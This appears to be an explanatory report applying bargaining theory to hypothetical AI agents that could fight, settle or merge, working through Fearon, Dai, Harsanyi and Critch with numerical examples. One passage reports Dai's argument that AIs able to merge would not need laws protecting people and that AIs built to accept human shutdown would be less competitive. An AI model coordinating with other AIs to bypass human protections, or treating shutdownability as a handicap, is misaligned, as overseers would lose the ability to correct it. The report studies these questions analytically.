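# What merging adds for AI agents that can already bargain and trade

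## Why fighting is wasteful, and what it means for agents to merge

Bargaining theory studies how parties with conflicting interests divide something they all want, and why they sometimes fail to agree even when agreement would benefit everyone. Political scientists use it to explain wars, and legal scholars use it to explain why some disputes go to trial. Researchers who study advanced AI apply it to a more speculative case, in which two powerful AI agents with different goals can damage each other and no court or police force has authority over them.

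Such agents could fight, settle or merge. If they settle, they stay separate and agree on how to divide whatever they would otherwise fight over. If they merge, which humans cannot really do, both hand their resources to one agent built to pursue an agreed combination of their goals. Merging is worthwhile only if settlements leave something to gain, and a well-known argument about war implies that rational agents should usually be able to settle.

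### The bargaining range

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, and both know this beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that, however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on that same result at the start and skip the fighting. He calls war "inefficient ex post" for this reason. The puzzle is why rational leaders don't reach such an agreement.

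Suppose A and B can either divide a stake that each values at 1 or fight for all of it. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whatever the result. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 0.3, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

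That interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If A wins with probability $p$ and the two sides' costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, it runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. Its width is the sum of the costs, 0.2 in the example, which is exactly the value that a war would destroy. Making A stronger doesn't close the range. With a 0.9 chance of victory, A could hold out for at least 0.8, but everything from 0.8 to 1 would still beat war for both sides. Relative strength fixes where the range lies, and the costs of fighting fix how wide it is. (Fearon measures those costs against what is at stake, so the same destruction counts for more in a quarrel over something trivial.)

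In the example, both states expect a net gain from war, worth 0.5 to one and 0.3 to the other, but they have no reason to fight because each can get more by agreeing. This undercuts a popular explanation of war, that two states fight because each expects to gain more than it loses. The lack of a higher authority to stop states from using force doesn't help much to explain war either, since it leaves open why they would choose war over an agreement that is better for both.

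The result rests on three substantive assumptions, and it is worth seeing how each can break.

Fearon's proof that both sides can prefer a deal to war assumes that neither is risk-seeking. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. A risk-neutral agent gives a certain 0.6 share of the stake the same number as a 60 percent chance of all of it, and a risk-averse agent gives the certain share a higher number. If each side is offered a share equal to its chance of winning, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, either kind of agent gets at least what the gamble of war is worth to it and avoids the losses of war. Risk aversion widens the range of shares that both sides prefer to war. If one side is risk-seeking, there may be no such range. Suppose that A's utility from a share is the square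 of the share, so that half the stake gives it only a quarter of the utility of the whole. War is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.707 to match it, and B will concede at most 0.7. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. Whether AI agents would have them presumably depends on whoever builds or trains them.

The stake must also be divisible. If one side has to get all of it, A's share is either 0 or 1, and neither is between 0.5 and 0.7.

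The last assumption is that there is a true probability of victory and that both sides know it exists. In the worked example they also know its value. Fearon's proof doesn't require this, because two sides with conflicting estimates can still work out that there is some range of deals they both prefer to fighting. But they may not know where that range lies, which matters a great deal.

For simplicity, Fearon treats each side as a single decision-maker that suffers its own losses from war. This leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks such cases are important in practice.

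### Why a deal may still fail

So a bargaining range exists under broad conditions. The literature has four main explanations for why rational agents might still fail to reach a deal within it.

- Each side may hold private information, meaning facts about its strength, costs or aims that the other side does not know, and it has a motive to misrepresent those facts to get a better deal.
- A side may be incapable of commitment, that is, of binding itself now to an action that it might later prefer not to take, so that its rival would rather fight today than rely on a promise it expects the other to break.
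- The stake may be indivisible, losing most of its value when split, as a throne or a holy site does, so that no feasible division falls inside the range.
- The two sides may make incompatible demands, as in the example that DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives of two AIs that each lock a successor into claiming 60 percent of the same resource before either can check what the other has done.

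Fearon explained wasteful conflict by private information, commitment problems and indivisibility, though he put little weight on indivisibility, since states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) asks why wasteful conflict would happen between AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at or beyond the human level. It defines costly conflict as any outcome to which all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. Fearon had assumed that where good solutions exist, the parties will coordinate on one of them. The paper drops that assumption, which allows a further explanation, incompatible demands.

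They also claim that, apart from a few implausible cases, their list of causes is complete for agents that maximise expected utility (agents that always choose the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability). If they are right, anyone who thinks merging helps such agents avoid a costly fight should be able to name the cause it removes.

The argument relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that, when nobody has private information, agents that can draw lots together and make commitments conditional on each other's commitments can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. So if every equilibrium is wasteful even without private information, the agents must be unable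 either to commit or to randomise over something they cannot split. Private information can also cause waste by itself, because an agent unsure of its rival's strength may sensibly gamble on a tough demand. These are the only cases in which every equilibrium involves conflict. But rational agents need not be in equilibrium at all. Each may guess wrongly about the other's strategy, and they may then make demands that are individually reasonable but incompatible.

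The remaining possibilities are odd. Two agents might settle into a wasteful equilibrium even though both know of a better one. Or an agent might refuse to cooperate because it suspects that its counterpart punishes only agents that cooperate. Clifton and colleagues think both are unlikely, which seems fair.

Indivisible stakes fit their scheme a little awkwardly. In a footnote, they argue that if two rational agents fight over something that cannot be split, and no side payment could make up for losing it, then the fight isn't wasteful in their sense, because there is no outcome both would prefer. In the appendix, they still count a fight as wasteful if a lottery would have been better for both agents but they cannot hold one. Unusual preferences call for similar caution. A spiteful agent counts its enemy's losses partly as gains, which makes war less bad for it and narrows the range of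 deals both sides prefer to war.

Clifton and colleagues call their argument informal, and it holds only for expected-utility maximisers, which future AI agents may not resemble. It is still the best checklist available.

### What merging is supposed to do

In *trade or merge?*, posted to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) proposed that AIs might merge. The post begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, because the managers and employees who act for the merged firm have aims of their own and must be monitored for as long as the firm exists.

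Dai thought that two AIs face the same choice, with the large difference that they can build a third AI, transfer all their information and physical assets to it, and give it a utility function that is a weighted average of theirs. The weights set how much each original agent's goals count in the merged agent.

Suppose a merged agent gives A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, and has to choose between two plans. The first plan gets 0.7 from A's utility function and 0.4 from B's, for a weighted score of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. The second gets 0.5 from A's function and 0.8 from B's, for a weighted score of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. The merged agent chooses the second plan, which B's function favours, even though A has the larger weight. The weights set the rate at which the merged agent gives up some of one goal for more of the other, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't guarantee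 A 60 percent of anything.

Merging could beat trade because the merged AI has no private aims that somebody must keep in check, so it avoids the permanent agency costs of a merged company. The two founders have to verify only that the AI they are building together will maximise the agreed function, and they have to do this only once. Dai considered this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, which is roughly what a wary trading partner would want to know. Trade would still incur its old costs. Dai concluded that, "if this analysis is correct", any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent that maximises a weighted average of everybody's goals.

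Dai extended the idea to minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function if a trustworthy third party checked that each member had done so. The process might stop at two large blocs, since no third party would be left to check them.

The message is short and contains no model, and its argument relies heavily on the claim that trade keeps its old costs. But the founders' ability to verify a machine as they build it would also be useful to traders. Two AIs that can jointly build a trustworthy successor could presumably also build a trustworthy referee, give it the power to enforce a contract, and remain separate agents. Clifton and colleagues describe a merger of this sort as a way to make a treaty stick, in which the AIs build a successor whose goal is to act as the treaty requires. On that reading, merging is one commitment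 device among several. The founders also have to agree on how to weight their goals before they build anything. Each would like a larger weight for its own goals, so some of the haggling that Dai counts among the costs of trade will recur in the merger talks. A weighted average is also not always acceptable to both sides. Within two months, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gave examples of rational AIs that would refuse one.

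The idea later became popularly known as the values handshake. LessWrong's *values handshakes* page reproduces the best-known version, by the essayist Scott Alexander. One superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so they rewrite themselves as a common successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, partly because the merged agent could use each resource for whatever it suits best without trading, and partly because it would present a united front to outsiders.

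The point about resources is correct, but it depends on which treaty merging is compared with. For example, one region of space might yield either 10 units of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and another either 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks split each region evenly and never trade, they make 7 units of each. A merged agent would specialise and make 10 of each, but so would two separate AIs whose treaty gave each of them the region that suits it. Merging therefore gains each side 3 units over the first treaty and nothing over the second.

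### How much is left for a merger to add

A fair test therefore compares a merger with the best settlement the agents could actually reach. Neither can exceed the first best, which is the largest total value attainable if information were complete and every promise were kept. The residual gain is the value a merger yields beyond the best reachable settlement, before subtracting the merger's own costs.

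In the example with the stake of 1, the first best is 1, since A and B can share the whole stake and destroy none of it. A war leaves 0.8. (The two sides' values can be added here because both are shares of the same stake, but paperclips and thumbtacks have no common unit.) If private information causes talks to break down one time in ten, and war follows, bargaining yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 on average. A merger could then add at most 0.02, and only if merger talks succeeded whenever settlement talks had failed. If the agents would quarrel over the weights just as often as they quarrel over the shares, the residual gain is zero.

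Two larger claims depend on how much agents gain by merging when they can already bargain, trade and study each other closely. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on those laws for protection. He added that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or alter it would seemingly be unable to merge with AIs that lack that design, and would be less competitive as a result. Both arguments are much weaker if separate agents with good contracts can do nearly as well as a merged one.

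## When enforceable contracts can do everything a merger does

Two agents that could write a contract for every possible situation, and could rely on each other to keep it, would gain nothing by merging. The argument for this uses the idea of an efficient outcome (economists also say Pareto optimal), meaning one where no attainable alternative gives either side more without giving the other less. It goes like this:

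1. If the set of attainable outcomes is convex, a property explained below, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of the two sides' utilities.
2. A complete contract fixes what each side does in every possible situation. If both sides have to keep it, such a contract can reach any efficient outcome.
3. So for anything a merged agent would bring about, some contract gives both founders at least as much.
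4. The residual gain is therefore at most the first best minus what the real settlement achieves.

The upper bound depends only on the claim about contracts, since a merged agent can't improve on an efficient outcome. The claim about weighted sums matters for the reverse comparison, because it implies that a merged agent with the right weights can imitate an efficient contract. Where that claim fails, merging can achieve less than contracts can.

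### Efficient outcomes and weighted sums

Each plan that A and B could carry out together can be plotted as a point on a graph, with A's utility, $u_A$, on one axis and B's, $u_B$, on the other. The set of these points is convex if the straight line between any two of them lies entirely within the set. At any point on the outer edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, for which no attainable point has a higher value of $w_A u_A + w_B u_B$. An agent built to maximise that sum has no reason to choose a different plan.

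This doesn't hold without convexity. Suppose A and B have only three options, worth 10 to A and 0 to B, 0 to A and 10 to B, or 4 to each. The compromise is efficient, because switching to either of the other options makes A or B worse off. But it doesn't maximize any weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 4, and at least one of the lopsided options scores 5 or more.

If A and B toss a coin between the two lopsided options, each expects 5, which beats the 4 from the compromise. The compromise is then no longer efficient, so it doesn't matter that no weighted sum selects it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, also uses randomisation to make the set of achievable expected utilities convex. In his model, two players build a machine to act for them. He assumes that the machine can choose randomly between two policies (complete plans for how to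 act on whatever it observes) at the start and stick to the choice. He then proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities.

People who discuss AI mergers usually credit the weighted sum to the economist John Harsanyi, who derived it differently in 1955. He started with a group that has preferences of its own. If the group and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

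The reasoning in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) has two parts. The indifference condition makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. Because the members and the group all evaluate a lottery by averaging over its outcomes, that dependence has to be linear. For example, suppose a coin toss gives either an outcome worth 8 to A and 7 to B or an outcome worth nothing to either. A values the toss at 4 and B at 3.5, and the group must value it exactly halfway between the two outcomes. So the utility the group assigns to the pair (4, 3.5) must be halfway between those it assigns to (0, 0) and (8, 7), and a rule that works this way for all pairs is a weighted sum.

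Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later economists gave several correct proofs. The indifference condition alone permits zero or negative weights. The theorem needs a stronger condition to exclude them, which *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists separately as strong Pareto. Under this condition, the group prefers any change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

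In 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that maximising a weighted sum of traders' utilities gives the result of trade, if the weights are chosen so that each trader can pay for what they receive out of what they own. *Yquilibrium* (2023) explains that, at these weights, an extra dollar adds the same amount to the sum whoever receives it. The method needs convexity. *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) gives a matching result for risk-averse traders with uncertain endowments, in which every Pareto-optimal allocation has such weights.

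*The Economy's Potential* (2022) works through a case with two consumers, two goods and three units of each good. A planner who weights the consumers equally gives each of them two units of the good they like more and one unit of the other. Without a planner, if each consumer starts with 1.5 units of each good and they trade at equal prices, they swap half a unit for half a unit and reach the same allocation.

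Negishi's weights depend on what each trader brings to the market, so they have no particular moral standing. Some climate models use them to weight regions, and *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) warns that the resulting solution generally doesn't maximise social welfare in an ethical sense, though it is Pareto efficient. The weights in an AI merger would presumably be similar, since they would reflect each founder's bargaining power.

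### Contracts that reach the same outcomes

The classic economic support for the claim about contracts is the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. It holds that markets can reach any efficient outcome under certain conditions, including that a planner can first move any amount of wealth between the traders.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each would normally do best by exploiting the others. The agents can agree to binding contracts that move reward between them depending on what happens. If the range of possible contracts is rich enough and every agent can see the full state of the environment, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, including points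 that play never reaches. Binding contracts are therefore enough to reach the best joint outcome in this model without a merger. But the conditions are demanding, since the agents have no private information about the state and cannot break a contract once they accept it.

### An example with two sites

Suppose A and B contest two sites, X and Y. A values X at 8 and Y at 2, while B values X at 3 and Y at 7. Each starts with half of each site, which is worth 5 to A and 5 to B. If A trades its half of Y for B's half of X, A ends up with 8 and B with 7.

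A merged agent would compare weighted values. It would use X for A's goals if $8w_A > 3w_B$, which means that the ratio of A's weight to B's is above 3/8. It would use Y for B's goals if $7w_B > 2w_A$, which means that the ratio is below 7/2. For every ratio between 3/8 and 7/2, it would therefore choose the same allocation that the swap produces. If the weights add up to 1, A's weight can be anything from about 0.27 to about 0.78, and the founders' choice of weights within that range doesn't affect the allocation.

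Outside the range, one founder would refuse to merge. At a ratio of 4, the merged agent uses both sites for A's goals, and B gets 0 when it could have kept 5. Critch lists as a limitation of his result that a policy can be Pareto optimal even if it ignores one player completely. The players therefore need another way to ensure that each does at least as well as it would without an agreement.

For some outcomes, a contract is more convenient than a merger. Suppose A is stronger, and the two agree that A should have all of X and a quarter of Y. A then gets 8.5 and B gets 5.25, which is efficient and better for both than getting 5 each. A contract only has to state the fraction. A merged agent can arrive at this division only if the ratio is exactly 7/2, and even then it has no reason to choose a quarter, because every way of splitting Y has the same score. The founders would have to add a tie-breaking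 rule or, as Critch suggests, alter their utility functions slightly so that the edge of the attainable set curves.

The swap also shows why agents need to agree on packages. B would lose 1.5 by transferring its half of X alone, and A would lose 1 by transferring its half of Y alone. If A and B formed a committee in which either could veto any single transfer, neither transfer would go through. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that systems with gaps of this kind in their preferences can do better by their own standards if they contract in advance to fill the gaps, which brings them closer to having a single utility function. A LessWrong commenter objects that the argument considers only a "myopic veto rule", under which the system judges each trade in isolation. If the objection is right, a less short-sighted pair could settle by accepting the whole swap while keeping their separate preferences.

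### The upper bound

If the site values are in dollars and so can be added, the best possible total is $8 + $7 = $15. If talks break down one time in five and each side then keeps its half of both sites, A and B together expect 0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $10 = $14, so merging could add at most $1.

When the two agents' goals have no common unit, a similar limit applies to each side separately. If talks fail one time in five, A expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 and B expects 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. A merger that produces the same allocation as the swap can add at most 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A merger could give A more than that only by giving B less. As with the single stake, a merger reaches these limits only if merger talks succeed whenever settlement talks fail.

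The argument also depends on two separate agents being able to carry out any plan that a merged agent can, which isn't quite true. A merged agent might think a problem through once where two agents would each have to do so, or might coordinate movements too fast for two agents exchanging messages. If merging makes new plans possible, the first best includes them, and even a perfect contract falls short of it by the value they add. For agents that communicate at machine speed, the shortfall is probably small, though nobody seems to have estimated it.

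### Contracts too long to write

A complete contract can be enormous. If two agents make ten decisions in a row and could observe any of four things before each one, there are $4^{10}$ possible histories, just over a million, and the contract needs an instruction for every one. According to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, when the agents can detect who has deviated from the best joint plan, contracts need at most as many adjustable terms as the square of the number of environment states. Games in general need more, by a factor equal to the number of possible combinations of the agents' actions. For an environment with 100 states and two agents with five actions each, that means up to 10,000 terms in the easier case and 250,000 in the general one.

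A merged agent doesn't need the list. Critch relies on a standard fact about planning, that the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after another. The merged agent can therefore store its objective and work out what to do only in the history that occurs. This is the strongest argument for merging when enforcement is perfect. If something happens that neither founder foresaw, a list of instructions won't cover it, but the merged agent can still look for the action that best serves its objective.

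But A and B can put an objective into a contract too. They could write terms for the situations they can foresee and leave the rest to an arbitrator, an AI that they build together to maximise the agreed weighted sum. Both sides would have to give the arbitrator the facts it needs and obey its rulings, which is easy to assume here but may be hard to arrange in practice. The more situations they leave to the arbitrator, the more the arrangement resembles a merger, and at some point which word to use is mostly a matter of taste. So the incompleteness of contracts gives merging an advantage mainly where the agents cannot build a good arbitrator or cannot consult it in time.

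### When the agents believe different things

So far A and B have agreed about probabilities. If they disagree, they might both refuse to create an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that Harsanyi's theorem fails when preferences rest on each member's own subjective probabilities.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai specified that the merged AI would average its founders' priors (the probabilities they start from) as well as their utility functions. Dai later described a case in which this goes wrong. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they may try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and could get 2 units by spending the dollar on something else. Because their priors differ, the AIs have guessed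 different combinations, and each is 90 percent sure that its own guess is right.

If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which beats 2. If they merge and average their priors, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of about 0.45. Trying either is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged AI declines both. The original AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge, because each would expect to lose 0.7.

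The merged AI may well be the most sensible of the three. The two guesses can't both be right, so at least one of the founders is badly overconfident. But the founders use their own beliefs to decide whether to merge.

Economists have found that this problem is hard to avoid. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) combines two conditions on group decisions. The group should follow its members when they all agree, and it should never rank one option at least as high as another unless some member does too. The paper shows that a group can meet both conditions and still respect all its members' preferences only if the members all have the same prior. Averaging beliefs with equal weights breaks the second condition. Dai's merged AI also breaks it by ranking declining above trying, which neither founder does.

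Critch's 2017 paper avoids this problem by keeping the two sets of beliefs separate instead of averaging them. The efficient joint agent uses A's beliefs to estimate how well a plan serves A's goals, and B's beliefs to estimate how well it serves B's. This agent would try both combinations on the safe, because each founder thinks one of the attempts is worth the dollar it costs them.

This has a strange consequence, which Critch illustrates with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9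 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't give them both 27. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it halves the cake whatever the colour. Above 2/3 it always gives the cake to Alice, and below 1/3 it always gives it to Bob. (At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it is indifferent between two of these options, and choosing between them by colour still leaves one of the two worse off than under the bet.)

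To do as well as the bet, the robot has to change the weights as it learns. Critch proves that, after any series of observations, an efficient joint agent chooses the action that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o)\,E_A[u_A] + w_B\,P_B(o)\,E_B[u_B],$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability that A's original beliefs gave to what the agent has observed, and $E_A[u_A]$ is A's expected utility by A's own beliefs, updated on those observations. The terms for B work in the same way. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets all of it. When the founders have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, the weights never shift relative to each other, and Harsanyi's formula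 comes back as a special case.

Small differences in foresight can add up. If one founder gave each of twenty independent events a probability of 0.6, the other gave 0.5, and all twenty occurred, the ratio of their weights would shift toward the first by a factor of $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. An agent that began by serving both founders equally would then work almost entirely for the first. Both would have accepted this arrangement at the start, since each expected to be the better predictor. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, NeurIPS 2018) presents a version of the result.

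It is less clear how much anyone really gains, because the extra 7 units that Alice and Bob each expect exist only because they disagree. Whatever chance someone assigns to red, they would expect Alice's and Bob's utilities to add up to 30 under the bet and 40 under an equal split. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since both sides favour the same plan for reasons that cannot both be right. The result also applies only to disagreement that remains after discussion, since Critch assumes that each player knows what the other believes and has no wish to change its mind. If Bob expects green because he has seen the cake, Alice should learn from him instead of betting against him.

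Dai has suggested that the shifting weights may be avoidable. In a discussion of AI mergers, Dai replied to a commenter who raised Critch's result that AIs able to merge would probably use decision procedures that still work after merging, and that updateless decision theory might already be one. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy based on its original beliefs and then carries it out, without reconsidering each step in light of what it observes. Dai was tentative about the suggestion and set aside logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that one could in principle calculate), which Critch's model also leaves out.

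He seems to be right about the weights. Suppose the robot is updateless, meaning that it scores whole policies before it sees the cake, using each founder's own beliefs and fixed weights of 0.5. The bet scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27 and the equal split scores 20, so it chooses the bet without changing any weights. The weights shift only for an agent that decides afresh after each observation. But the updateless robot still gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red, so updatelessness changes how one describes the merged agent without changing the bet it makes.

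Alice and Bob don't need a merged agent to make that bet. They could own the cake separately and sign an agreement that Alice takes it if it looks red and Bob takes it if it looks green. Each would again expect 27, and no merger could offer either of them more without offering the other less. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) expect efficient contracts between parties with different beliefs to settle bets implicitly, and think that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed. They add that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract once they know who has won. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather not hand it over, but a binding contract would make him do so, just as a merged agent would.

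## Private information: how much it costs, and why merging does not remove it

Alice and Bob could agree on an efficient contract because each knew what the other believed and wanted. Agents that hide such things from each other may never sign one, even if both sides would be certain to keep it. An agent might hide how much a war would hurt it, how well it would fight, or how much it wants what is in dispute. The value lost depends on which of these facts it hides and whether it knew them when the talks began.

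### Gambling on a tough demand

In an example from Slantchev's *Causes of War* (2005), two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 10 billion dollars. A would win a war with probability 0.65 and would spend 2 billion fighting it, so war is worth 4.5 billion to A. B's cost of war is either 1 billion or 4 billion, and only B knows which. If it is 1 billion, B expects to gain 2.5 billion by fighting and will reject any smaller offer. If it is 4 billion, B expects to lose 0.5 billion by fighting and would rather give up the whole territory.

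A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B's cost is the higher one. It could offer B land worth 2.5 billion, which B would accept whatever its cost, and keep the other 7.5 billion. Or it could demand everything, which gets it 10 billion with probability 0.7 and a war with probability 0.3, for an average of 8.35 billion. So A demands everything, knowingly accepting a 30 percent risk of war for the chance of better terms. A war against the lower-cost B destroys 3 billion, so the gamble destroys 0.9 billion on average.

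B can't remove the risk by saying that its costs are low, because being believed is worth 2.5 billion and it would say the same if they were high. Fighting is more convincing. Slantchev supposes that each battle costs B 0.1 billion if it is the low-cost type and 0.5 billion if it is the high-cost type. Fighting five battles to win an offer of 2.5 billion leaves a high-cost B with nothing, but a low-cost B still comes out 2 billion ahead. After five battles, A has good reason to believe that B's costs are low, and the two can settle. This fits Slantchev's report that 64 percent of wars between states since 1815 ended in a compromise and that the median war lasted under six months. If he is right, private information often leads to less destruction than a fight to the finish would.

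The 30 percent risk depends on A being very unsure about B's cost. Replacing the two possible costs with a range shows how the risk shrinks as A learns more. The calculation below is original to this report and uses invented numbers.

As before, the stake is worth 1, A wins a war with probability $p$, and A's own cost of war is $a$. A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. All it knows about B's cost is that any value between $m-w$ and $m+w$ is equally likely, so $m$ is the average and $w$ measures A's uncertainty. If A demands a share of $p+d$, B accepts when its cost of war is at least $d$, which has probability $(m+w-d)/2w$. War is worth $p-a$ to A, so an accepted demand is worth $d+a$ more to A than war. A's average gain over war is therefore

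$$(d+a)\times\frac{m+w-d}{2w}.$$

Each increase in $d$ raises $d+a$ and lowers $m+w-d$ by the same amount, so their product is largest when the two are equal, at $d=(m+w-a)/2$. But A has no reason to demand less than $p+m-w$, since every possible B accepts that much. The formula therefore applies only when it gives a larger demand, which is when $w$ exceeds $(m+a)/3$. If $w$ is smaller, A demands $p+m-w$ and war never happens.

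With $p=0.6$, $m=0.15$ and $a=0.1$, the results are as follows.

| A's uncertainty, $w$ | B's possible costs | A's demand | Risk of war | Expected destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.70 | 1/3 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.675 | 1/8 | about 0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.23 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, B fights if its cost is below 0.1, which happens one time in three. Such a B has an average cost of 0.05, so with A's own cost of 0.1, a war destroys 0.15 on average. Compared with making the safe demand of 0.60, A gains about 0.033 on average by gambling, and B loses about 0.083. The difference of 0.05 is the average loss from war, one third of 0.15.

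The risk of war can vanish even if A doesn't know B's cost exactly. In the bottom row, B's highest possible cost is still more than three times its lowest, but A doesn't demand more because it would lose too many deals. The risk depends on how large A's uncertainty is relative to the costs of war. If the uncertainty and every cost double, the risk stays the same and the expected destruction doubles.

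The sharp cut-off comes from assuming that every cost in the range is equally likely. If the lowest costs are very unlikely, A can demand slightly more than the safe level at almost no risk, and it always will. Suppose the probability distribution is a triangle that peaks at 0.15 and falls to zero at both ends of the range. Halving the uncertainty, from $w = 0.08$ to $w = 0.04$, then cuts A's risk of war from about 7 percent to a little under 2 percent. With tails like these, better knowledge of B makes war rare but doesn't rule it out.

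### Unknown costs and unknown strength

In all of these examples, both sides know the odds of victory. That makes peace easy in principle, because both prefer dividing the stakes at those odds to fighting, whatever their costs of war, and neither has to reveal anything. War happens in the example only because A makes the demand and does better by gambling. A firm rule of dividing the stakes at the known odds would remove the whole loss, and it would work equally well for drawing a border or setting the terms of a merger.

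Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that each side is either strong or weak and only it knows which. A strong side beats a weak one with probability $P$, and two strong sides are evenly matched. If a strong side thinks there is a chance $q$ that its rival is weak, it expects to win a war with probability $qP+(1-q)/2$. Two strong sides facing each other both reason like this. The shares they would need in order to prefer peace add up to

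$$1+q(2P-1)-(\text{total costs of war}).$$

When $q(2P-1)$ is larger than the total costs, two strong sides together need more than the whole stake, so no split satisfies both. If $P$ is 0.8 and a war costs 0.2 in total, this happens whenever $q$ is above 1/3. Either strong side would accept half if it knew the other was strong too, but each hopes it is facing a weak rival.

Under any scheme that either side can refuse, some encounters have to end in war, even if both sides announce their strength and the split depends on what they announce. If war never happened, a weak side could claim to be strong without risk and get whatever a strong side would have got. Each side would then expect the same share whether it was strong or weak. The two expected shares can't add up to more than 1, but two strong sides together insist on more than 1, so at least one side would refuse the scheme when it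 was strong.

To see how many, take the same numbers with $q$ at 1/2 and let each side bear half the cost of a war, 0.1. Both report their strength to a mediator. If one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, the mediator gives 0.7 to the first and the rest to the second. If both report that they are weak, they get half each, and if both report that they are strong, they fight. An honest weak side gets 0.5 against a weak rival and 0.3 against a strong one, for an average of 0.4. If it bluffs, it gets 0.7 from a weak rival but has to fight a strong one, which is worth 0.1 to it, so it still averages 0.4 and gains nothing. A strong side expects 0.55, the same as it could get by refusing the scheme and fighting. War breaks out in a quarter of encounters and destroys an average of 0.05 per encounter. With these numbers, no voluntary scheme has a lower risk of war.

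Political scientists and economists have proved more general versions of this. Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, showed that when two agents are unsure of each other's fighting strength, no possible agreement rules out a fight if fighting would destroy little enough. When a fight would destroy more, even a strong side will accept a modest share to avoid it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, distinguished hidden costs from hidden strength for a broad class of bargaining games in which either side can resort to force.

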